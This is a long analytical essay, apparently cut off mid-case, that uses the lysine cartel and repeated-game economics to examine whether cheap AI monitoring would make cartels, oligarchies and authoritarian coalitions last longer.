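# Cheap AI monitoring and the stability of cartels, oligarchies and authoritarian coalitions

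## The question and the ideas behind it

A cartel is a group of firms that agree to raise prices, restrict output or divide markets instead of competing. Each member profits from the agreement but could profit more by secretly breaking it while the others keep to it. Oligarchs who have divided up a country's industries face the same temptation, and so do the generals and ministers around a dictator. Members of such groups therefore put effort into checking on one another. If artificial intelligence (AI) makes this checking very cheap, the groups might last longer, which would harm everyone outside them.

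The lysine cartel of the 1990s shows how hard it can be for cartel members to check on each other. Lysine is an amino acid added to pig and chicken feed. In June 1992 the American company Archer Daniels Midland (ADM) met two Japanese rivals, Ajinomoto and Kyowa Hakko, in Mexico City and agreed to raise its price. Two South Korean producers, Sewon and Cheil, soon joined. Prices rose in some places and not in others. The European Commission, which enforces competition law in the European Union, found in a 2000 decision that the producers then "blamed each other for not respecting the price agreements". By the spring of 1993 the price was falling. Kanne (2000), in *United States v. Andreas*, the appeals-court ruling on two ADM executives, explains that the firms had fixed a price without fixing how much each could sell, so each had a motive to underbid and had to match the others' low bids or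 lose customers.

To fix this, the firms agreed on sales quotas in December 1993. Each firm would telephone its sales figures every month to Kanji Mimoto, an Ajinomoto executive, and any firm that had sold too much by the end of the year would have to buy lysine from those that had sold too little, an arrangement called a *compensation scheme*. Mimoto later explained that with his company's quantity guaranteed, "lowering the price is very silly". The price stayed at the agreed level in January and February 1994, and the firms finished the year fairly close to their quotas.

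Telephone calls and self-reported figures held that arrangement together. What happens to groups like it when watching the members costs almost nothing?

The question applies to much more than price-fixing. A *coalition* is any group whose members gain by keeping to a common line that each of them could break for private advantage. A coalition is *harmful* when its gains come at the expense of outsiders, as with a cartel or a group seizing power unlawfully. *Defection* is a member's breach of the line, and it took several forms among the lysine producers. From November 1992, Mark Whitacre, an ADM executive who sat in on the cartel's meetings, taped his fellow conspirators for the FBI. The producers undercut one another in 1993, and Sewon openly refused its quota in 1994. *Monitoring* means gathering information on whether members keep to the line, and *punishment* means any loss that the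 others impose on a suspected defector. ADM threatened Sewon with a price war and extra shipments into Korea, and hinted at a takeover. In a dictator's circle, a suspected defector may be removed from office or killed.

### What a coalition has to get done

A cartel has to do more than catch cheats. In *What Determines Cartel Success* (2006), Levenstein and Suslow surveyed a wide range of empirical studies and grouped cartels' problems into coordination, cheating and entry. Members have to agree on terms, hold each other to them, and keep outside firms from entering the market to profit from the cartel's high prices.

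The lysine cartel's main difficulty was agreeing on terms. The producers settled the price in one meeting but took a year and a half to agree on volumes. ADM wanted a third of the world market, while Ajinomoto, the old leader, thought ADM deserved less and doubted that it could make so much. ADM let its rivals tour its plant in Illinois to prove its capacity. In October 1993, as Kanne recounts, ADM's vice chairman Michael Andreas threatened to flood the market unless the producers reached a deal. They agreed on 67,000 tonnes for ADM and 84,000 for Ajinomoto, out of an expected total of 245,000.

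Economists have written most about cheating, largely because George Stigler argued in 1964 that secret price cuts undo cartels. Levenstein and Suslow report that successful cartels invest in monitoring their members, through joint sales agencies or regular reports to each other or to a third party, and much prefer this to punishing cheating with expensive price wars. Cartels in Austria needed to know what each member had sold even though they could enforce their agreements in court. Austria allowed many cartels until 1995 and treated their registered contracts as legally binding, yet Fink, Schmidt-Dengler and colleagues (2017), in *Registered cartels in Austria*, found that quota cartels there also used regular reporting and compensation schemes.

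New producers had already disrupted an earlier lysine cartel. Until the 1990s three Asian firms made all the world's lysine, and at times charged $3.00 a pound. Then ADM opened a plant that, by the European Commission's account, essentially doubled world capacity. Cheil also began producing, and the price fell to about 70 cents. In March 1991 the three incumbents had agreed on a "hotline" for reporting breaches of their agreement, but it didn't help them against ADM, which wasn't part of that agreement.

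A ruling clique has counterparts to all of this. Its terms divide offices, commands and business monopolies among allies who could otherwise remove the ruler, an arrangement political scientists call *power sharing*. But a ruler strong enough to hand out a ministry can usually take it back. *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* argues that courts and legislatures cannot easily restrain a dictator, because they respond to whoever appoints their members. The dictator can make a promise to share power more believable by giving a political party control over who gets office.

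Defection in a clique ranges from leaking secrets to plotting a coup, and secrecy makes it hard for the ruler and his allies to detect it in each other. Boix and Svolik (2013), in *The foundations of limited authoritarian government*, argue that parties, legislatures and advisory councils help dictatorships survive partly because they ease this monitoring problem. Allies who meet the ruler regularly in a council can better see what he is doing. Cliques also face entry from rival parties and from businessmen who have grown rich without permission, much as a cartel faces entry from a new lysine plant. They keep these entrants small by controlling licences, land, credit and the freedom to organise.

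The parallel has limits. A firm that leaves a cartel goes back to competing and may profit, but a general who breaks with a dictator may be killed. Power within the group also differs. A dictator usually commands the people who watch the other members. ADM could threaten Sewon, but it did not command a police force with access to Sewon's offices.

### Who watches whom

That difference in power determines what effect cheap monitoring would have. Under *mutual monitoring*, the members, or a body answerable to all of them, can check every member, including the leader. Under *one-sided monitoring*, a leader can watch the other members, but they cannot watch the leader.

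A cartel in organic peroxides, chemicals used in the plastics and rubber industries, came close to mutual monitoring. It began with a written contract in 1971, and an independent body reviewed the members' detailed sales figures. From 1993 that body was AC Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy that made no peroxides. The European Commission found that AC Treuhand also organised meetings, mediated conflicts, proposed market shares and hid incriminating evidence. *Commission fines members of organic peroxides cartel* (2003) described the cartel as the longest-lasting the Commission had uncovered up to then.

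The lysine producers never agreed on a single outside auditor. They reported their sales to Ajinomoto, the largest member, which also had its own sales to report. Sewon said it would accept a quota of 34,000 tonnes if outsiders audited the other members' 1992 sales, but otherwise wanted 37,000. It proposed that one accounting firm examine every member. The Japanese companies wanted each member to use its own accountants, and by May 1994 ADM also refused any other arrangement. Without the audit it wanted, Sewon held out for the larger quota.

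In a dictatorship, one-sided monitoring is easier to build because the ruler already has the security service. Its effect on the coalition is hard to predict. Boix and Svolik hold that power sharing succeeds only when the allies can credibly threaten to rebel. A ruler who uses software to read every ally's messages has less to fear from a rebellion, and so less reason to keep sharing power. The ruler might then stay in office longer while purges break up the coalition. Because a regime and its ruling coalition can last for different lengths of time, evidence about how long one lasts will not settle how long the other does.

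The monitoring described so far takes place inside the group. *Outside detection* is the discovery of the coalition itself by an authority, a victim or a journalist. AI could make this cheaper too. The two kinds of detection also interact, because members who check on one another have to communicate and usually have to write things down, which can leave evidence for outsiders to find. Vollmer, in *Cartels an ever present danger*, calls a cartel "in essence a communication offence".

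The lysine case supports his argument. *Caught in the Act* (Hammond 2005), a speech by a senior official of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, describes the scoresheets that such cartels use to track each firm's sales against its allocation. In January 1995 the lysine producers met in an Atlanta hotel room to read out their tonnages for the year, and the FBI filmed them. After the FBI raided ADM, Ajinomoto began destroying its papers in Tokyo. But Mimoto overlooked a set he had stored at home, and the FBI obtained those too.

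The scoresheets could not have exposed Whitacre, however, because ADM was on course to meet its quota while he was making his tapes. He had invented a story about a saboteur at ADM's plant, and when the FBI came to investigate, he offered to inform on the price-fixing to save himself. To catch someone like him, a coalition would have had to watch his conversations and movements, which is far more intrusive than adding up tonnes of lysine. This is quite possibly also the kind of monitoring that AI would make cheaper by the largest amount, because people once had to do the listening.

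### The worry about AI

Forethought, a research organisation that studies how societies might handle the arrival of very capable AI, states the worry directly, though it would like to see such tools built. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, which it published, describes six technologies that could help groups reach agreements and stick to them. Confidential monitoring is the one closest to this report's question. Forethought observes that checking whether the other side is keeping a deal is currently "expensive and noisy", and that many deals never happen for that reason.

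Under the proposed remedy, two organisations jointly hire an AI auditor and specify the questions it should answer. The auditor goes through all of one party's data and asks for anything important that seems to be missing. It then sends both parties a report stating its conclusions and how confident it is that it had proper access and that nobody tried to mislead it. The auditor's operators delete the data.

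This design would settle almost exactly the kind of dispute Sewon had with the Japanese producers. Sewon wanted to know whether Ajinomoto had really sold 84,000 tonnes in 1992 and Kyowa 46,000. An auditor that could answer that question and disclose nothing else would have removed at least one reason for refusing outside accountants. It would also have left less evidence for the FBI to find. An ordinary scoresheet makes it easier both for members to catch cheating and for outsiders to detect the cartel. A confidential auditor might do only the first, which is why it would appeal to a harmful coalition. Forethought also sketches a neutral system that takes each side's private position and looks for a deal without revealing it to the others. That would be relevant to the bargaining over terms, which took the lysine producers eighteen months.

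Forethought warns that coordination tools, especially confidential ones, could enable price-setting, crime rings and coup plots, and it lists collusion among AI companies against the rest of society as a further danger. (Other writers have examined AI-enabled coups separately.) It still expects that speeding up some versions would do more good than harm, because it thinks that the benefits are very large and include helping the rest of society organise against such abuses, that somebody will probably build the tools anyway, and that some applications offer little scope for misuse. These are judgements, and the essay has no data on how often harmful groups would adopt the tools or how much longer those groups would last. Forethought calls the balance an open question. It also considers confidential monitoring technically difficult, since the useful versions would need to be very reliable.

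The hoped-for benefits rest on the same mechanism as the harms. Governments that distrust each other could verify a treaty without revealing their secrets. AI developers who would prefer to go more slowly, but fear that a rival will race ahead, could check that the rival was also holding back. These agreements have the same structure as the lysine agreement, in that competitors promise restraint and want proof of it. Whether outsiders should welcome the result depends on what the members are restraining.

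The argument that AI would prolong harmful coalitions has three steps. AI lowers the cost of detecting defection, easier detection deters defection, and less defection makes the coalition last longer. People tend to treat these steps as a single claim, but each needs its own evidence, because showing that one holds gives little reason to believe the next.

AI's ability to read many sales records is not enough to make monitoring cheap, because members who mean to cheat can falsify the records, perhaps with AI of their own. Forethought concedes that claims are much harder to verify when the party being inspected manipulates its data. To deter cheating, the other members must also be able and willing to punish it. In August 1994, Sewon openly told the other producers that it wanted 50,000 tonnes for the following year, and it held to that figure in October while ADM threatened to drive the price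 down to $1.30 a kilogram. Better information about Sewon's sales would not have changed those negotiations, because the others already knew what Sewon wanted.

Another reason to doubt that less defection would make coalitions last longer is that they also end for other reasons. Levenstein and Suslow conclude that cartels fail most often because of entry and bargaining problems, and only occasionally because of cheating. The organic peroxides cartel had independent checks on its members' sales, but it ended in 1999 when they could not agree on quotas. In January 1995, the lysine producers met in Atlanta, compared the past year's sales with their quotas, found the gaps small, and discussed allotments for 1995. FBI raids ended the cartel later that year.

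## Why easier detection should make a coalition last

The best reason to expect cheap monitoring to strengthen coalitions comes from *A Theory of Oligopoly* (Stigler, 1964). Stigler wanted to explain why the few large sellers in a market (an oligopoly) only sometimes manage to act together like a single monopolist, although they would always profit from doing so. He argued that they have to detect each other's secret price cuts, which is much easier in some markets than in others.

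### Stigler's detective problem

A seller who wants to cut prices secretly has to tell customers, who may tell rivals. Stigler calculated that if each discount has a 1 per cent chance of reaching a rival, a seller who offers it to 100 customers runs a 63 per cent risk that a rival hears of at least one. With 1,000 customers, discovery is practically certain. Secret cuts therefore make sense only for a few large buyers, and Stigler predicted that colluding sellers would keep to the agreed price for small shops but cut it for chain stores. He also expected collusion to work best against governments that open sealed bids in public, because everyone can then see a cheating seller's price.

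In most markets, though, members can't see each other's prices and have to infer cheating from the customers they lose, some of whom leave for other reasons. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the members to a gambler who suspects a loaded die. If chance alone would make the gambler lose about 30% of rounds, losing 20 out of 50 might be bad luck, but losing 400 out of 1,000 is hard to explain that way.

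Members can detect cheating sooner if they pool their records. In one of Stigler's examples there are ten sellers and 100 buyers, and nine buyers in ten would normally stay with their supplier. A cheat could raise its sales by about half before any rival working alone had grounds for suspicion, but by only about 29 per cent if the nine rivals combined their information. But Stigler noted that one of the firms supplying the data may be the cheat. He thought that even inspecting a seller's accounts gave limited assurance, and that there was no substitute for getting the prices from the buyers.

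Stigler's ideal remedy was quotas with a compensation scheme like the lysine producers', backed by inspection of each member's output. When a cartel can't enforce its agreement this well, it has to either keep its price close to the competitive level, so that members have little reason to cheat, or limit itself to the parts of the market it can police. Poor monitoring therefore reduces the members' profits even if the cartel survives.

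Stigler admitted that he had little evidence for this. His most relevant figures covered American steel in 1939, where discounts from the list price were largest for the products whose actual prices varied most from sale to sale. He called his evidence "fairly favorable" but not strong. He also warned that the many stories of conspiracies broken up by secret price-cutting were a biased sample, because successful conspiracies are less likely to be discovered.

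### How much the future is worth

Stigler thought that cheating would mostly stop once the other firms discovered it, because they would match the lower price and remove the cheat's advantage. But by then the cheat has already had some weeks of extra sales, so a firm may still have reason to cut its price this month even if it expects the others to match it next month.

Game theorists model the cartel as a *repeated game*, in which the same members face the same choice each period and can respond to what happened before. In a version by the economist James Friedman, members who infer cheating return to ordinary competition permanently. A member considering cheating must then compare a one-time profit with all the cartel profits that would have followed. The comparison depends on the *discount factor*, the weight between 0 and 1 that a member gives to next period's gain relative to this period's.

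A simple case shows how detection enters. Take a cartel of *n* equal members who together earn a profit of 1 each period, so that an honest member earns 1/*n*. A cheat undercuts the others very slightly and takes the whole 1. In each period of cheating, the others catch the cheat with probability *q*, and from the next period everyone competes and earns nothing. Call the discount factor *d*. An honest member can look forward to

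1/*n* + *d*/*n* + *d*²/*n* + … = 1 / [*n*(1 − *d*)].

The cheat earns 1 now and has a probability of 1 − *q* of being able to do the same next period, and so on. That is worth

1 + *d*(1 − *q*) + *d*²(1 − *q*)² + … = 1 / [1 − *d*(1 − *q*)].

Cheating doesn't pay if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Rearranging gives

*n* ≤ 1 + *dq*/(1 − *d*).

Suppose a period is a month and *d* is 0.99, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 1 per cent a month. If members have a 5 per cent chance of catching a cheat each month, the cartel can hold up to five members, and raising that chance to 50 per cent lets it hold up to 50.

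If an authority also has a 2 per cent chance each month of ending the cartel, next month's profit is worth only 98 per cent of what it was worth before, so *d* falls to 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.9702. With a 50 per cent chance of catching a cheat, the limit then falls from 50 members to 17. For simplicity, this assumes that the authority imposes no fine and ends the profits of honest members and cheats alike.

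| Monthly chance of catching a cheat | Most members, no authority | Most members, authority ends the cartel with 2% chance a month |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 2 |
| 50% | 50 | 17 |
| 100% | 100 | 33 |

Better detection from outside therefore offsets the effect of better detection inside the cartel. To cancel the whole improvement in internal detection from 5 to 50 per cent, the authority would need a little over an 8 per cent chance of detecting the cartel each month.

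These figures are illustrative, and nobody should read them as estimates for real cartels. The assumption that a cheat can take the entire market is especially strong. Few firms have the capacity to do it, and rivals who suddenly sold nothing would surely notice. Overgaard and Møllgaard (2005), in *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly*, give a more general condition that relaxes it. They write *T* for the temptation, meaning the extra profit from one period of cheating, and *D* for the deterrent, meaning the profit a member loses in each later period if the cartel breaks down. Collusion can hold if

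*d* ≥ *T*/(*T* + *qD*).

Setting *T* to *n* − 1 honest shares and *D* to one share gives the limit above. But a firm short of capacity might be able to raise its profit by only half a share. With *d* at 0.99, a monthly detection chance of about 0.5 per cent would then be enough to deter it from cheating, however many members the cartel had. AI monitoring would therefore add little to the stability of a cartel whose firms are patient and have little to gain from cheating.

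In the condition, the chance of getting caught, *q*, is multiplied by the loss from punishment, *D*, so doubling either has the same effect. Quite a small risk of discovery may deter a general who would lose his life for plotting. This is true only if the coalition never punishes an innocent member, which is an assumption of the model.

The limit on a coalition's size also depends on how quickly its members discover cheating. In the example, the limit is eight members if they always discover it but only after twelve months, and 100 if they always discover it within the month. An auditor would make a big difference just by replacing annual checks with monthly ones.

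Easier detection should make a coalition last longer because it leaves a margin for bad times. The limit alone doesn't show this, since members have no reason to cheat below it and the agreement was never worth making above it. A five-member cartel with a 5 per cent chance of catching a cheat needs a discount factor of at least 0.988, while one with a 50 per cent chance needs only 0.889. If a recession or a rumoured investigation made members value next month's profit at 0.95 of this month's, the first cartel would break up and the second would survive.

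Even then, survival is possible but not assured. Overgaard and Møllgaard stress that the same conditions usually allow many outcomes, from full collusion to none, and that firms may need to talk to each other to settle on one.

### Price wars without a culprit

Members of real coalitions make mistakes about who has cheated. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) built its model around that problem and changed how economists interpret price wars.

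In the model, several firms sell an identical product. Each firm privately chooses how much to produce, and everyone sees the market price. The price falls when total output rises, but it also moves with random changes in demand that no firm can observe. A low price might therefore mean that a firm has overproduced or that demand has fallen.

The firms agree to restrict output and choose a *trigger price*. They keep doing so as long as the market price stays at or above the trigger. If it drops below, they all return to ordinary competitive output for a fixed number of periods, regardless of the price during that time, and then resume colluding.

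A firm considering producing a little extra must weigh the additional profit against a higher risk of setting off a price war. The cartel chooses its terms so that the two balance exactly, and no firm cheats. But demand sometimes falls enough to push the price below the trigger, which starts a price war even though every firm has kept to the agreement.

The firms start a price war even though they can all work out that nobody had a reason to overproduce, so weak demand must have caused the low price. If they ignored low prices, firms could overproduce without risk and would start doing so. Once the others have gone back to competitive output, no firm can do better by restricting its output alone.

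Price wars in this model are therefore part of how a cartel keeps going. Green and Porter used the model to challenge the common view that repeated price collapses in an industry must mean that attempts at collusion keep failing.

Price wars are still expensive. Suppose that weak demand sets off a war in one collusive month out of 20, and each war lasts ten months. The cartel will spend a third of its time at war. If better information cut the false alarms to one month in 100, without making real cheating any harder to catch, the share would fall to about 9 per cent. Clearer information would also let the firms restrict output further. When prices are noisy, they do best by producing somewhat more than a monopolist would, giving up profit in collusive months so that they need fewer or shorter wars.

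Green and Porter's model applies only where firms can't reliably tell whether a member has cheated. It doesn't fit an industry that awards contracts by public sealed bids, or one where firms have "completely accurate and current market-share information". In the model, firms also can't single out a suspect, so everyone suffers in a price war. An AI auditor that could reliably establish each member's sales would remove the first condition and might well remove the second. The cartel would then have no need for price wars set off by weak demand.

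### Better punishments and better signals

Green and Porter considered one simple form of punishment, a spell of normal competition. In *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring* (1986), Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti looked for the best scheme among those that treat all firms alike. That scheme needs only two output levels and two sets of prices. Firms produce the low, collusive quantity until the price falls outside the first set. They then produce a punishing quantity until the price falls within the second set, when they return to the collusive quantity.

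In this scheme, members make the punishment as harsh as they credibly can and use it only for the prices that most strongly suggest cheating. *The Green-Porter model and APS(1986)* (2010), quoting a survey by Pearce, explains that a milder punishment would have to cover a wider range of prices to deter cheating equally well. The cartel would then punish itself more often, and the added prices would be weaker evidence of cheating.

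Harsh punishment hurts the firms that carry it out, so they may not go through with it. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the usual solution, known as carrot and stick. A firm that refuses to take part in the punishment prolongs it and delays the return to high profits, so even a firm that didn't cheat does better by taking part.

Kandori (1992), in *The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, proved that under certain conditions, members who get a more informative signal can still sustain every combination of payoffs they could before, and possibly others. He used the statistician David Blackwell's definition, in which one signal is more informative than another if you could produce the second by adding random noise to the first. For instance, exact sales figures are more informative than the same figures with random errors added.

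Intuitively, a better signal can't rule out an arrangement that already worked, because members given exact figures could add the errors themselves and carry on as before. According to *Information in Repeated Games* (2010), a note by a former student of Kandori's, less noisy demand in the Green and Porter model makes the best arrangement better for the firms and the worst punishment more severe. The threat of a more severe punishment can in turn support a better agreement.

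Kandori's conditions are fairly restrictive. All members must see the same signal, the underlying game must be the same in every period, and the discount factor must stay fixed. The change in the signal must not alter members' expected profits from any given set of actions. The result covers strategies in which members don't choose their actions at random. It shows what members could sustain, but they might still settle on a worse arrangement.

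*Asymptotic Value of Monitoring Structures in Stochastic Games* (Kim and Obara, 2023) covers settings where conditions such as demand or interest rates change over time. Kim had earlier found a case in which members with a given discount factor could no longer sustain some outcomes after their signal became more informative, by a standard version of Blackwell's test. Kim and Obara show that, under some technical conditions, this loss doesn't occur when members are patient enough. More information can also hurt collusion when members receive it privately, or when it helps them choose the best moment to cheat.

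Kim and Obara also compare a noisy signal that arrives every period with a much more accurate one that arrives only occasionally, as an audit might. Neither signal is better by Blackwell's definition, but very patient members can sustain at least as much cooperation with the occasional one, because they can ignore the periods without news and wait for evidence that lets them punish efficiently. This may fail at a fixed discount factor, since a rare check might come too late to deter anyone.

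### Checking a large group

David Hume thought that two neighbours could agree to drain a meadow but that a thousand people could not, because each would try to leave the work to the others. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, ask how much information a large group would need to sustain cooperation.

A single alarm that rings whenever at least one member fails to cooperate can hold together a group of any size if nobody ever makes a mistake, because each member knows that cheating will set it off. But if every member occasionally slips by accident, somebody in a group of a thousand will slip almost every period, so the alarm will almost always ring whether or not anyone cheats. A market price has the same defect, since a small seller among many hardly affects it.

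*An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Pai, Roth and Ullman, 2014) proves that when no single member's conduct has much influence on what the others observe, and the discount factor is fixed, members behave in every period almost as if they would never meet again.

Sugaya and Wolitzky measure the group's information by its *channel capacity*, *C*, which is roughly the most that signals can reveal each period about all the members' actions. In a group of *N* members, cooperation is impossible if (1 − *d*)*N*/*C* is large. When members can see only a market price, *C* stays bounded as the group grows, so a group ten times as large needs members roughly ten times as patient. When there is a separate signal about each member, as with ratings of individual sellers on eBay, *C* grows with the group and size is no longer much of an obstacle.

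The monitor doesn't have to watch everyone all the time. Sugaya and Wolitzky analyse *random auditing*, in which every member faces the same independent chance each period of a check that reveals to the whole group what that member did. This is close to the best possible use of limited information. Each member's chance of being checked need only rise with the logarithm of the group's size, so going from ten members to 1,000 would roughly triple it. The total number of checks would still rise about 300-fold, so a large fall in the cost of each check would help.

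This result assumes that each member's temptation to cheat doesn't grow with the size of the group. That is reasonable for farmers who might sell a bit more than their quota, but not for the earlier example, where a cheat captures everyone else's profit. In that example, the required chance of catching a cheat rises almost in proportion to the number of members, so the total number of checks rises roughly with the square of that number. If every check reveals any cheating, a group of five needs about one check every five months, while a group of 50 needs about 25 a month. Cheap checks would be worth most to large coalitions exposed to this kind of undercutting.

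Information is of little use, however, unless the coalition can punish the particular member who cheated. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that a large group relying on collective punishments, such as price wars, can cooperate only if its members are extremely patient, and that the patience required grows nearly exponentially with the number of members. Even perfect information about everyone's results doesn't solve this problem, because the punishment depends on how many members appear to have cheated, and one member's cheating rarely determines whether the group is punished.

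Their example of a large cartel that works is the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, which has government approval, organises more than 7,000 producers and monitors their sales. Producers who break its rules may face searches of their sugar shacks, fines, and finally the loss of their farms. The threat of a general collapse in syrup prices would hardly deter any individual producer.

A monitor that could check anyone cheaply would therefore help most in coalitions that can already punish one member at a time. The lysine producers could do so through their compensation scheme, and a dictator can dismiss or arrest a minister. But in Sugaya and Wolitzky's model, random auditing covers every member and all of them see the results. A dictator who monitors only his ministers gives them no better evidence that he is keeping his own promises.

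## When better information does not help a coalition

Faster discovery let a cartel hold more members in the earlier calculation, which assumed that the cartel never punished an honest member by mistake. Without this assumption, getting information sooner can weaken a coalition.

*Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) compares three changes: a lower interest rate, shorter gaps between the partners' decisions, and faster reporting of the information that has built up. If the partners see each other's conduct perfectly, all three have the same effect of making cooperation easier. If the partners see only noisy signs of it, a lower interest rate still makes cooperation easier. But when the interest rate is already low, quicker decisions and quicker reports make cooperation harder.

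Delaying results helps partly because it keeps partners from learning when they could safely cheat. A partner who sees results only at the end of the quarter can't tell in the second month that a lucky start has made punishment unlikely. The partners can also judge the whole quarter's evidence together, which distinguishes cheating from bad luck better than judging each day's results separately.

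In the 1991 model, news comes as occasional events, which can be signs of either cheating or good conduct. If they are signs of cheating, the partners can punish when one occurs, and some cooperation survives however fast they act. But if they are signs of good conduct, the partners have to punish when none occurs. Over a very short period there will usually be no event even if everyone is honest, so the partners would be punishing almost constantly, and cooperation collapses. An intercepted message about a plot would be a sign of cheating.

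### Why quick reactions cause false alarms

*Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (Sannikov and Skrzypacz, 2007) proves a stronger result for two firms in a market like Green and Porter's, where the price depends only on total output and chance. The firms receive noisy information continuously, without sudden revealing events. As the time between output adjustments shrinks towards zero, the most the firms can earn falls to what they would earn with no agreement.

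An invented example shows why. Suppose that when a firm overproduces for a month, that month's average price falls by two standard deviations, or twice the typical size of its random swings. Suppose also that the cartel can deter this only if a month of cheating raises the chance of a price war by 20 percentage points. If the firms check the price and adjust output once a month, they can set a trigger price so low that bad luck starts a war in only about 0.2 per cent of months when no firm cheats.

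If the firms instead check and adjust every day, a day's cheating earns a thirtieth as much, so it needs only a thirtieth of the deterrent. But a daily price is much noisier than a monthly average, and cheating now moves it by less than 0.4 standard deviations. The firms have to run thirty poor tests a month instead of one good one, and chance price movements set off a price war in about 11 per cent of months when no one cheats. With hourly checks, the figure is about 50 per cent. Once the periods are short, halving their length halves the profit from cheating in each period but reduces the risk of a false alarm in each by only about 30 per cent.

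An agreement to collect prices hourly but judge them monthly fails because firms can't commit to ignoring what they have already seen, as Sannikov and Skrzypacz explain. A firm that sees high prices early in the month knows that it can overproduce for the rest of it. A firm that sees low prices will cut back to avoid a price war. Its rival expects this and overproduces from the start, because the other firm will bear part of the cost of bringing prices back up.

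In their numerical example, with an interest rate of 10 per cent a year, firms that adjust output 100 times a year can earn at most 1.5 per cent more than they would without an agreement, compared with 12.5 per cent more if they shared a monopoly's profit equally. Profits are highest when firms adjust output at some intermediate speed, which they would choose if they could verify each other's choice. If each firm can choose its speed secretly, each will want to be as fast as possible, and collusion ends. Software that lets every member react to the market within seconds could therefore hurt a cartel that polices itself by watching the market price.

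Compensation payments don't solve the problem either, because the firms can't tell from the price who overproduced. For example, they could take turns as the only producer and extend a firm's turn if the price is low, since a low price suggests that the idle firm has been selling secretly. But the producing firm would then have a reason to push the price down itself.

The theorem holds only if punishment is limited. If the firms could bind themselves to pay unlimited fines to a third party, they could come close to full monopoly profits. The theorem also doesn't apply if an independent agency publishes an industry survey at fixed intervals, because the firms can then base punishment on the survey and ignore the daily price.

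### What changed in the lysine cartel

The lysine producers first tried to police a target price. At a dinner in Chicago, European executives blamed ADM for low prices, and ADM's Mark Whitacre answered that "one can point a lot of fingers". ADM was overproducing, but the others couldn't prove it from the price. Sannikov and Skrzypacz argue that a new target backed by the threat of a price war would also have failed. Monthly reports of each firm's sales avoided both problems because they showed who had sold too much and covered a long enough period for evidence to accumulate.

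The cartel also needed a remedy aimed at the firm that had oversold. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007), in *Collusion under monitoring of sales*, studied a market in which everyone knows how much each firm sells but not what it charges. They found that punishing all firms alike can't sustain any collusion there, but a compensation scheme can.

The lysine case fits this theory but isn't a clean test of it. The agreement of December 1993 both introduced individual sales reports and settled the long quarrel over volumes, so nobody can say how much of the calm that followed came from the reports. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2011) describe the sales figures in the lysine and citric acid cartels as self-reported and generally impossible to verify. If the reports did help, it was because they tracked the right thing, individual sales, even though they were much less reliable than market prices.

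### Information that helps the cheat

Even accurate information about individual members can do harm. *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018) retells a story about two sellers who each bring a cart of ice cream or umbrellas to a park. Without a forecast, one can bring ice cream and the other umbrellas, and each does well on average. If they know the weather in advance, both bring whatever will sell that day and have to share the sales at a lower price.

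Better information can also fail to help cartels that divide territory. In the cartel for choline chloride, an animal feed additive, the European and North American firms agreed to leave each other's home markets. A firm in such a cartel will notice if a rival starts selling in its home market, and it can set its own price without knowing what its rivals charge in theirs. It would mainly need to know those prices to enter its rivals' markets.

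Suppose a rival charges either 60 or 100 in its home market, with equal probability, and supplying the customer would cost an invader 40. An invader that doesn't know the price does best by offering just under 100, which wins half the time and gains about 30 on average. An invader that knows the price can wait until it is 100 and gain about 60. The cartel has to deter cheating even when the gain from it is largest, so the information doubles the gain it must deter. If a breakdown would cost the invader 10 in every later period, the formula from the previous section gives a minimum discount factor of 0.75 without the information and 0.86 with it.

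Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that under these conditions more precise information about rivals never makes the ideal division of the market easier to sustain, and usually makes it harder. This is consistent with Kandori's result, which covers only signals that all members see. Members can agree to ignore part of a shared signal, but they can't enforce such an agreement when only one firm has the information. In MIT News' *Study offers new view of how cartels work*, Wolitzky said of entering a rival's market, "I can do it better if I have this information about your market".

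The assumption that a firm always notices an invasion is strong. When Sugaya and Wolitzky relax it, so that better information also makes invasions easier to detect, the cartel does best with a moderate amount of information. With no information, a cheating firm risks discovery only if it wins customers. With complete information, it can invade when the rival's market is most profitable. The more slowly demand changes, the less the members should know, because last month's figures are then a better guide to this month's opportunities.

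They also show that secrecy can help even when demand never changes. A mediator tells one firm to alternate between high and low prices and doesn't tell its rival when each price applies, so the rival can't pick an especially good moment to invade the firm's market. But when both firms are equally patient, the proof covers only discount factors between 0.148 and 0.149. Members with discount factors that low would hardly care about the next period, so the proof shows little more than that the effect is possible.

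Some cartels limited what members knew about each other's sales. Members of a cartel in isostatic graphite, which is used to make electrodes and semiconductors, passed a calculator around a meeting in Italy. Each secretly added its own sales, so they all saw only the total. The European copper plumbing tubes cartel at first circulated a spreadsheet of every producer's deliveries. From 1998 its members sent their figures to the World Bureau of Metal Statistics, which returned only totals. This cartel also protected home markets, and until at least 1995 national certification labels made foreign tubes easy to spot.

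Of the four cartels that Sugaya and Wolitzky identify as relying heavily on totals, three divided up home markets, compared with 10 of the 20 others in the same survey. The difference isn't statistically significant. Firms may also have been more willing to report honestly when rivals wouldn't see their figures, which would explain the use of the calculator just as well.

### The secret bid in Kumatori

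A better-documented case is a bidding ring in the Japanese town of Kumatori, where just over 20 building contractors took turns winning public contracts. Town officials leaked the secret maximum price to them, and the designated winner normally bid just below the others. *The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, 2021) reconstructs the ring's methods from court rulings.

In August 2006 the town invited bids for a housing complex about 17 times the size of the ring's average project. The ring chose Imakatsu Construction to win. Its owner, Kitagawa, directed the contractors' cooperative. A contract this large gave the four other bidders a strong reason to cheat. The ring collected their copies of the building plans straight after the town's briefing and kept them until the day before the auction, to make it hard for them to work out their costs. Nobody told them what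 Imakatsu would bid. In earlier auctions they had received their instructions two days ahead, but this time Nishio, the cooperative's vice-director, showed each of them a slip of paper with a figure above 700 million yen on the day of the auction.

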